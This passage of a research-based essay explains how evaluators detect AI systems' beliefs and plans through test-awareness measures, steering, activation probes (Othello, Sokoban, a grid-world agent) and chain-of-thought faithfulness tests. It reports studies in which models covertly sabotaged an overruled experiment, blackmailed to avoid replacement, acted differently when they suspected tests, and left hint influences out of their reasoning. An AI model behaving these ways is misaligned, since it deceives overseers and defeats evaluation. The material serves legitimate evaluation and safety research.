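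*Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's work with this kind of tool, reports that the tool found signs that Claude suspected a test in 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real sessions. None of this suspicion appeared in Claude's visible reasoning. Both figures depend on how often the tool reports suspicion that isn't there, but the gap between them is hard to explain by such errors alone.

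### Fewer remarks, better recognition

AISI's results for Opus 5, which Anthropic reproduces, show how much the measures can differ. The model mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of runs, but when AISI asked it to tell real sessions from synthetic copies of them, it was right 95% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy at picking out the synthetic copy |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% |
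| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% |

AISI attributes the low rate of remarks mainly to new methods for making its test environments realistic. That may well be right, but the remarks would also become rarer if models recognised tests just as often and mentioned it less. Anthropic's separate audit also found that Opus 5 voiced less suspicion than earlier models, and Anthropic says it is unclear why.

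The remarks don't show a steady trend either. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion significantly more often than its predecessors. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that two counts for that model pointed in opposite directions, and that Anthropic seemed confident one was wrong. A falling count is therefore poor evidence that tests have become more convincing.

### Sorting runs by stated belief

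Evaluators can compare the model's behaviour in runs where it said it suspected a test with its behaviour in runs where it did not. Anthropic has found less misbehaviour in Claude Opus models when they voice this suspicion, as most people expect.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study, found no clear link between voiced suspicion of being tested and misbehaviour in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model played an AI lab's research agent, which had objected to an experiment and been overruled. In 11 of 20 runs it secretly interfered, for instance by swapping in a file of zeros so that the experiment appeared to succeed but did nothing. It interfered in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion (58%) and 4 of the 8 where it did not (50%), but with so few runs the margin of error on the difference is about 45 percentage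 points either way.

More runs would shrink the margin, but the split would still be a correlation. Suppose an agent in a test can open a memo that forbids a harmful shortcut in elaborate language. Reading the memo makes the agent suspect a test, and also makes it less likely to take the shortcut because it now knows the rule. The agent would then take the shortcut less often in runs where it suspects a test, even though the suspicion itself has no effect.

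| | Runs | Voiced suspicion | Harm, whether or not suspicion was voiced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the memo | 50 | 80% | 10% |
| Did not read it | 50 | 20% | 50% |

Harm occurs in 9 of the 50 runs in which the agent voices suspicion that it is being tested (18%), and in 21 of the 50 in which it doesn't (42%). A tester who saw only these totals would probably conclude that the agent behaves well because it thinks someone is watching.

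The influence can also run the other way, since an agent that has already decided to refuse may mention a test as one more reason. An agent that thinks for longer also has more chances both to grow suspicious and to reconsider. For all these reasons, the harm rate among unsuspecting runs is not simply the *h*real in the formula. Lynch and colleagues find it striking that Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion more than any other model and also committed nearly all the covert sabotage (the other eleven models together produced one case in 220 runs), but they do not claim that one caused the other.

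### What kind of test does it think it is?

"It's a test" can mean several things, and the differences matter for Gemini. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini three sets of staged tasks. In one, the model could falsify records to meet a target. In another, it had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints but could open the file containing the answer. The third was a version of the blackmail scenario, without the instruction about pursuing goals that Hopman and colleagues had found so influential. A language model read Gemini's full reasoning and judged whether Gemini thought the situation was contrived and, if so, what it thought the situation was.

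| What Gemini took the scene to be | Unethical actions, compared with its overall rate |
| --- | --- |
| A trap meant to make it break its rules | Avoided them |
| A test of its ethics or safety | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play without consequences | More |

Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly thought the scene was contrived as it did in general. The last two rows make some sense, since bluffing in a card game is not wrong. Other cases are harder to explain. In one run, Gemini called the task "a classic AI ethics test", then manipulated the data anyway and exclaimed over "an incredibly clever puzzle".

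*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) studied sabotage by Gemini models in 17 simulated settings. Suspecting a test usually made the models act more safely. But sometimes a model recognised that a scene was testing for a particular bad action and took that action for this reason, for example because it concluded that the scene was testing its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass.

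In the formula, *h*test can therefore be higher than *h*real, and a measured rate of 2% may overstate the danger instead of understating it. The Gram results fit this. Gemini misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and the rate tended to fall close to zero when Lindner and colleagues made the environments more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. (Since those nudges may have supplied a motive as well as a hint that the scene was staged, the drop cannot all be put down to realism.)

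Google DeepMind does not excuse Gemini's behaviour on the grounds that it took the test for a puzzle. A model that easily slips into solving puzzles may do the same at work when a real problem looks like one. The researchers also acknowledge that sorting runs by stated belief gives no direct causal evidence, so what Gemini says about puzzles may not explain its behaviour.

### Changing the belief from inside

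To find out whether the belief causes the behaviour, a tester has to change the belief and leave everything else alone. *Steering* attempts this by adding or suppressing a pattern in the model's activations while it runs.

According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic looked for internal features of Sonnet 4.5 that had become much more prominent during alignment training. Many were related to fakeness or testing. Suppressing one for "fake or suspicious content" greatly reduced the model's remarks about tests and increased its misaligned behaviour, as would be expected if the model had been behaving well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

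Suppressing awareness had milder effects in later models. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing it in Opus 4.6 led to "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and had little effect elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the tests on Mythos Preview, reports the same pattern, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did normally. In Opus 4.7 the effect on deception was slightly larger than before, though Anthropic still called it modest.

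The pattern suppressed in these experiments responds to "fake or suspicious content", so it may help the model spot swindlers as well as staged scenes. Without it, the model might help a swindler because it has become gullible, even if being tested never affected its behaviour. Anthropic itself raises this possibility for Opus 4.6, suggesting that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and would happen in real use too. One check would be to suppress the pattern while the model handles records of real misuse attempts. If its cooperation increased by the same amount there, the staged tests had not made it look better behaved than it is in real use.

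Steering can also fail to change the belief. In Opus 4.6, it reduced the model's statements about being tested but had much less effect on its unstated awareness. Strong steering can also break a model. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, some combinations of steering strength and layer made Qwen3-32B return empty answers.

The paper's own steering experiment pushed models the other way, towards "this is a test". This raised the average score for voiced awareness by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the steering direction influences what models say, even though it barely predicts which prompts lead them to remark on being tested. The experiment did not measure whether the models behaved any better.

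Google DeepMind's researchers point out that steering is more useful for finding problems than for dismissing them. If a model behaves perfectly in a test but misbehaves once a tester uses steering to suppress its awareness of being tested, the misbehaviour is worth reporting, even if it might be a side effect of the steering. When a model misbehaves in a test and steering makes it stop, the change is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because the steering may have altered much more than its belief that it was being tested.

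### What a tester can do

The most direct remedy is to build tests out of real work. Souly and colleagues started from records of their own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. They summarised the task in each session and had their testing software re-enact it with a simulated user and simulated tools. The models could hardly tell the copies of these everyday tasks from the originals. The best model picked correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. AISI later found better prompts for the question, and Opus 5's 95% suggests that such copies need continual improvement.

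The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests, even with the same software. The models' output often cited the unusually high stakes and the sensitive subject. More realistic tool output can't fix this, because the model may be right that nobody would normally give it such a task. Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion does less damage to a test if its mix of tasks matches the mix in use, since the model would then be equally suspicious in both. A tester who wants to study rare, high-stakes decisions can't easily arrange that.

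One compromise is to start from a real session and change as little as possible. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 included 163 scenarios that began with real sessions. Anthropic chose these sessions because they offered good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. The opportunity was already part of the original work, so nobody had to invent a dramatic reason for it.

In any test, the tester should report results separately for runs in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested and runs in which it did not, and state what kind of test it suspected. Pooling a run that Gemini took for a trap with one it took for a puzzle would hide two opposite effects. The tester should also state whether they could read the full reasoning and whether the count includes abandoned attempts.

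Since a model may suspect a test without saying so, it also helps to work out how much unspoken suspicion would change the conclusion. In one of AISI's tests, Opus 5 took over a session in which an AI agent had already begun to compromise safety research, and it actively continued in 2 of 1,482 runs, or 0.1%. It mentioned testing in 2.8% of runs, and excluding those makes almost no difference to the rate. But if it had recognised 95% of the runs as tests without saying so, and both failures came from the remaining 74, its rate in runs it took to be real would be 2.7%, about twenty times the overall rate. The true share is unknown and may not be close to 95%, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one while working. AISI says it cannot be confident that the result carries over to real use.

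## Reading beliefs and plans from a network's internal states

Where staged tests and direct questions fail, an investigator can look for a system's beliefs in its activations instead.

Suppose the driverless van now runs on a single neural network and keeps no log of labelled objects. One night it hits somebody pushing a bicycle, and its recorder has saved the network's activations. The investigator wants to know whether the network represented a person in the lane when the van passed the last point where it could have braked safely.

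### The procedure

1. Choose one fact and one moment, here whether a person was in the lane at the last safe braking point.
2. Collect driving clips for which a second source, such as a simulator, gives the true answer. Clips with and without a person should otherwise be alike. If most of the people appear at dusk, the probe may learn to detect dusk.
3. Run the network on each clip and record its activations at a chosen layer.
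4. Train a probe to predict the answer from the activations alone.
5. Test the probe on kinds of situation that it did not meet in training, such as people pushing bicycles on unlit roads.
6. Train the same type of probe on made-up labels, to see how much it can learn by memorising.
7. Change the activations so that the probe's answer flips, and see whether the van's braking changes too.

The simplest probe is linear:

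*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*).

Here *h* is the list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. The matrix *A* has one row of weights for each possible answer, and multiplying a row by *h* gives that answer a score. The numbers in *b* raise or lower each score by a fixed amount. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities *p* that add up to 1. Training adjusts *A* and *b* but does not change the van's own network.

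A toy network has two activations, *h* = (2, 1). The row for "person" is (1, −1), the row for "no person" is (−1, 1), and *b* is zero. The scores are 1 and −1, so the probe gives "person" a probability of 88%. To make the edit in step 7, the investigator can add the "no person" row to *h*, which changes it to (1, 2). The probe now gives "person" 12%.

The 88% means that activations like these usually went with a person in the training clips. It depends on the probe and the clips as well as on the network, so it is not the van's own estimate. An investigator who needs that estimate, for example to distinguish negligence from recklessness, has to do more than copy the probe's output.

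### Checking that the probe did not learn the answer itself

A probe is also trained, so it may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For their *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The network could not have learned these tags, so a probe could only get them right by memorising each word's tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

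| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes have similar accuracy on the real task. But the largest one did nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the network had learned the grammar. Shrinking that probe's hidden layer barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made it much more selective.

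For the van, the investigator could give each street in the clips a random label and train the same type of probe to predict those labels. If the new probe succeeds, the original may have recognised streets where people often cross.

A control task should preserve the shortcut the tester suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's chain of thought would work when patched into the model. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

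Control tasks assume that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, but the activations usually contain the word's identity, which a probe can use to look up the label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method looked the least selective of those compared when judged by a control task, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it does not prove that the probe itself learned the task.

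### Why a readable fact may not be a used one

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. But the network may not use it. The van's activations could reveal the colour of a pedestrian's coat, because the colour was in the image, even if the colour had no effect on braking.

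Editing the activations is a direct test of whether the network uses the information in them. If the van brakes for a person, but stops braking when the investigator changes "person" to "no person" in its activations, the braking depended on something the edit changed. The investigator should also try random edits of the same size, because a big enough change in any direction can disrupt a network.

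A successful edit can still mislead, because the direction that the probe found may represent "obstacle" as well as "person", and the edit would then have changed more than the tester intended. A failed edit is even harder to interpret, because the network may store the same information in several places and the edit may have changed only one of them.

### Four conditions for calling it a belief

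*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. The conditions were written for language models that represent statements as true or false, but they also apply to the van.

| Condition | What it requires | A check on the van |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the system ought to know the answer | The probe agrees with a second camera on clear daytime clips |
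| Coherence | Readings are consistent with each other | The probes do not report both a person in the lane and an empty lane |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | A probe trained in cities also works on country roads |
| Use | The system acts on the state in the way one would expect of a belief | Editing the state changes the braking |

All four requirements are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even when the investigator is looking for a false belief. They argue that the investigator should first establish the method on questions the system almost certainly knows the answer to, and then use it where the system may be wrong. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy.

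A probe's accuracy alone does not show that it detects truth, because other properties coincide with truth in any practical set of test sentences. Other researchers had built probes that told true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected some other property that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

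A tester can check whether a system's beliefs are coherent without knowing which of them are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a system should not believe that it is both even and odd. Coherence alone is too weak a condition, because an internal state representing "most Westerners believe this" could pass many of the same checks as one representing "this is true".

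Uniformity matters mainly to the tester, because if every topic needed its own probe, a tester could read beliefs only where the answers were already known. Herrmann and Levinstein mention some weak evidence against uniformity in language models, where the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The tester edits the model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it had been using the belief. For this check, the tester needs some idea of what the model is trying to do, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would give different answers. So even with access to the activations,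 a tester cannot determine what a system believes without assuming something about its aims.

### The Othello network

The best-known example of the whole procedure is a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on the board game Othello for *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3", with no description of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

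The researchers could replay each game with an ordinary program, so they knew whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer.

As a baseline, the researchers ran the same probes on an untrained network with random weights. Those probes were wrong on about 26% of squares, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". An untrained network can therefore still contain a good deal of readable information about the board, simply because its activations depend on the input moves.

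Next, the researchers changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12 with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, which the network could not have memorised. This is strong evidence that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves.

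*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network represents squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. The direction for "mine" stands for black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black cannot use it. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for probes for black and white. Adding the matching direction to the activations was also enough to edit the network's representation of the board, with an average of 0.10 errors.

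An investigator who fails to find a belief may therefore have described it in the wrong terms. For example, the van's network might have no direction for "person" but a clear one for "object the van is about to hit".

The network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues expected it to work out the board in its earlier layers and the legal moves in later ones. In the second half of the game, it often worked out the legal moves first. They suggest that it uses a shortcut once few squares are empty, since most of those left are then legal moves. Editing the internal representation still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both methods.

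### Good predictions from an incoherent map

The Othello experiments give good evidence for accuracy and use. Coherence is harder to establish because it depends on whether the network treats situations consistently, rather than on any single reading. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised tests for coherence in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

They first show that predicting legal moves is a poor test of a world model. Imagine a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into any column that is not full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, would make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns rarely fill up. It would fail only if it were tested on sequences of moves long enough to fill a column.

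Their two tests therefore use longer continuations. If two routes through a city end at the same junction and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be open to both. Vafa and colleagues call this *compression*. If the two routes end at different places, some onward route should be possible from one but not the other, and the model should accept that route only where it is possible. They call this *distinction*.

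Researchers trained networks on directions from taxi journeys in Manhattan, such as "east, north, north". Each set of directions began with the origin and destination, and the network learned to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random wandering.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current junction | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) |
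| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | About 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | About 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| True map | 100% | Not applicable | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The usual tests indicate that all three networks can track their location and navigate. The first also found the shortest route on 97% of journeys it had not seen. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that best fitted the third network's directions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. A true map with random errors added at the same rate came out much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

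The incoherence made the network trained on shortest routes bad at handling detours. When detours replaced 1% of its turns, it produced a valid route only about two-thirds of the time, and at 10% it nearly always failed. (If journeys were around 40 turns long, about a third would have included at least one detour at the 1% rate, which would mean that almost every journey with a detour failed.) The network trained on random routes still completed about three-quarters of journeys when random detours replaced 75% of its turns.

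So a correct reading of one belief does not show that the system can reason from it. Suppose one of these networks directs a driver into a wall after a detour. The location probe could show whether the network had lost track of where it was. If it had not, it probably lacked knowledge of which streets leave that junction. That gap in its general knowledge would need a different repair.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to two Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise that two openings had led to the same board. Existing tests had shown little difference between them. The scores depend on how improbable a continuation must be before the tester counts the model as rejecting it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids that threshold by testing models with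 adversarial sequences, and likewise warns that probes can wrongly suggest a world model is sound.

A second set of experiments tests what knowledge a network uses when it learns a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned to predict this force easily, but this network's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different sets of data.

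Where a world has a limited number of states, such as board positions, they label each state 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a few examples, and look at its answers to the rest. This is repeated with many random labellings to estimate two quantities:

- respecting state = probability of the same answer, given two inputs in the same state;
- distinguishing state = probability of different answers, given two inputs in different states.

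A network that always answered 1 would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so the tester needs both. On Othello, the networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the state of the board.

This result is compatible with the finding that editing the board changes the moves. The edits show what the network used while predicting moves, and the later test shows what it drew on when learning a new task from a few examples. An investigator needs the first kind of evidence to explain why a system acted as it did on one occasion, but the second kind matters more when deciding whether to put the system to a new use.

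The distinction matters for machines that act in the physical world, for which developers often build models that predict what a camera will show next. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) draws on Vafa's work to argue that good next-step prediction can be misleading. It suggests that predicting which situations lead to which others may matter more for decisions than predicting the right pixels.

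### Reading and rewriting a plan

Researchers can use the same procedure to look for what a system is going to do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error. Its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with, but they let it run its layers three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*.

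The researchers guessed that a plan, if there was one, would be spread over the squares of the board. For each square, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, whether up, down, left or right. Other probes predicted the agent's own steps in the same way. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square's position, so with five possible answers it had 160 weights. These probes did far better than similar ones that received the board itself, so they were probably not working out the agent's future moves on their own.

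Together, the predictions for all the squares looked like routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the agent first represented a short route that a wall or another box blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves at the start, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of what it would eventually do became steadily more accurate.

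All this could still have been a by-product of whatever really chose the moves. To find out, Bush and colleagues designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. Left alone, it took the short one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one:

*g′* = *g* + *w*,

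where *g* is the list of activations at a square and *w* is the probe's row of weights for the chosen answer. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way: probe's directions | Random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way: probe's directions | Random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
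| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent evidently uses these representations. Random edits also redirected it, in some cases about a third of the time, and their success varied widely from one set of random directions to another. A tester who tried a single edit without this comparison could easily have mistaken a disruption for a change of plan. The evidence that the agent compares plans by their consequences is weaker, since it rests mainly on examples.

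A plan shows what the agent was going to do, including things it did not do for their own sake, so it does not settle what the agent intended. A probe for "the load will spill" might activate whether the van spilled its boxes to stop itself or merely foresaw that they would fall. The tester still needs the causal definition to separate these cases. Reading the plan makes this easier, because the tester can change the situation and see whether the plan changes before the system acts. In the Sokoban examples, when one route to a target was blocked, the agent found another, as it should if the pushes were meant to reach the target.

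### A language-model agent and its own map

The investigator of the van accident wanted to know whether the van's action made sense given what it believed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to answer the same question for a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model. The model received a text grid showing walls, its own position and a goal, and had to reach the goal one step at a time.

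To recover the model's map, the researchers trained a probe to predict what was in a given square from its coordinates and the model's activations just before it began to reason. A probe with a hidden layer was right on about 70% of squares overall and nearly 76% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe was right on 39%. The decoded map marked several squares near the true goal as the goal and lost much of the detail of the walls. But even on the largest grids, the probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

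They then judged each move against both the true grid and the decoded map. Across the five grid sizes, about 87% of moves were the best available on the true grid and 82.5% were the best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from failing to aim for the goal.

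That is the right comparison to make, but these numbers support the conclusion only weakly. If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should usually fit that map better than the true grid, but they fit it slightly worse. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they forced the blurred map to give a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, the map accounted for more moves than the true grid, though extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as right. The 58% also needs a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so a map with random errors of the same size would make many wrong moves look right by chance.

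The edits did not establish whether the model used the map that the probes had found. The researchers replaced activations with ones from grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the map, did not change the model's moves. Replacing them in every layer at once did, but only at the text of the grid or at the last position before the model's answer. Replacing them at the grid text is close to showing the model a different grid, and replacing them at the last position is close to copying in a different answer, so neither result shows that the model used the map. By the standard of the Othello and Sokoban experiments, the map is readable but may not be the one the model uses.

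To test for plans, researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not work out later moves from its own earlier predictions. With activations from before the model reasoned, the decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. With activations from after the reasoning, this rose to 66.5%. For longer sequences, the decoder did better with activations from before the reasoning, getting the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. A larger decoder did no better overall, which suggests that the decoder was finding a plan in the activations and not solving the grid itself.

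When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. It might have treated the key as a goal or believed that there was a door somewhere. The behaviour fits both explanations, but probing for the belief that there is a door, then making an edit to remove that belief, could help to distinguish them.

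After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had moved on from representing the grid to choosing its next step. By then, the model could also draw on its written reasoning, so the belief behind a move may have been in that text rather than in the activations the probe read.

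## Using the system's own account of its reasoning

Suppose the agent that deleted a folder of customer records had written in its chain of thought, "These are only temporary files, so I can remove them". When its user asked why the next day, it said it had thought the files were temporary. Both statements suggest a mistake, but they are different kinds of evidence. The agent wrote the first before it acted, so that statement may have influenced the deletion, whereas the later answer can only describe it.

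A chain of thought shows the belief behind an action only if the stated belief affected the action and the text leaves out nothing that mattered as much, such as the agent noticing that nobody checks the folder. An explanation the agent gives afterwards must draw on more than the transcript, so it adds nothing if an outsider who read the same transcript would give the same explanation.

Pausing the agent to question it just before it acts gets an answer closer to the time of the decision, but the question can change the decision, because an agent asked whether the files are temporary may then check. To avoid this, a tester can copy the session, question the copy and let the original continue.

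### Planting a hint

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reports the factors that influenced the answer. In the usual test, the tester asks the model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the tester checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which it does.

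*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that suggested answers swayed language models even though the models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned the suggestions. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to *reasoning models*, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

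Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Across 10,276 switched answers, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so these percentages depend on the test as much as on the model.

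The way of scoring the reasoning also matters a good deal, as Young's results for each type of hint show.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to a language-model judge | Acknowledged, according to keyword rules plus a panel of judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You chose B last time" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it is B | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists B as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
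| The grading software expects B | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found B | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The judge in the middle column decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The keyword rules accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and the panel ruled only on reasoning without such a phrase. The large gap for the professor hint suggests that the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but, in almost half of cases, did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Finding a suspected influence in a chain of thought therefore may not show whether the model acknowledged acting on it.

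Investigators need the reasoning itself because the final answer usually leaves much of it out. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models suppress what they have recognised, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Cues that arrive through tools

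An agent like the one that deleted the folder gets much of its information from files, emails and web pages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source of information affects the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought. The study used 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model could learn the user's politics from either the user's message or a tool's output. Some cues stated the preference and others left the model to infer it, for instance from a chain of emails.

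The researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. They then calculated

unstated adoption = *f* × (1 − *s*),

where *f* is the share of answers that followed the cue and *s* is the share of those in which the reasoning stated the decision. If 50% of answers follow the cue and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, unstated adoption is 20%.

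All 15 models stated the decision less often when the same text came from a tool or when they had to infer the preference. Unstated adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

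Some of these answers may have had nothing to do with the cue. Gema and colleagues counted an answer as following the cue if it took the user's side and the model had taken no firm position without the cue. A model with no firm position can take the user's side by chance. Chance probably explains a larger share of the matches when the model had to infer the cue from a tool's output, because answers followed the cue least often there. That would make the reasoning look less faithful than it was. Still, the difference between tools and messages appeared in every model.

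### Editing the text and resampling it

Testers can use hints to look for omissions in a system's stated reasoning, but to find out whether that reasoning affects the action, they have to change it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short or paraphrased Claude's chains of thought, or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks.

A model's reasoning may affect its behaviour even if editing that reasoning by hand changes nothing. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage models from blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by people or taken from other runs had little effect on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the behaviour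 completely. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit their train of thought.

Their alternative is *resampling*, which means running the model again many times from a chosen point in a recorded run. They applied it to the scenario in which models facing replacement blackmail someone:

1. Take a run that ended in blackmail and choose a sentence in its reasoning, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".
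2. Delete that sentence and everything after it, and have the model continue from there 100 times.
3. Keep the continuations in which the replacement sentence means something different.
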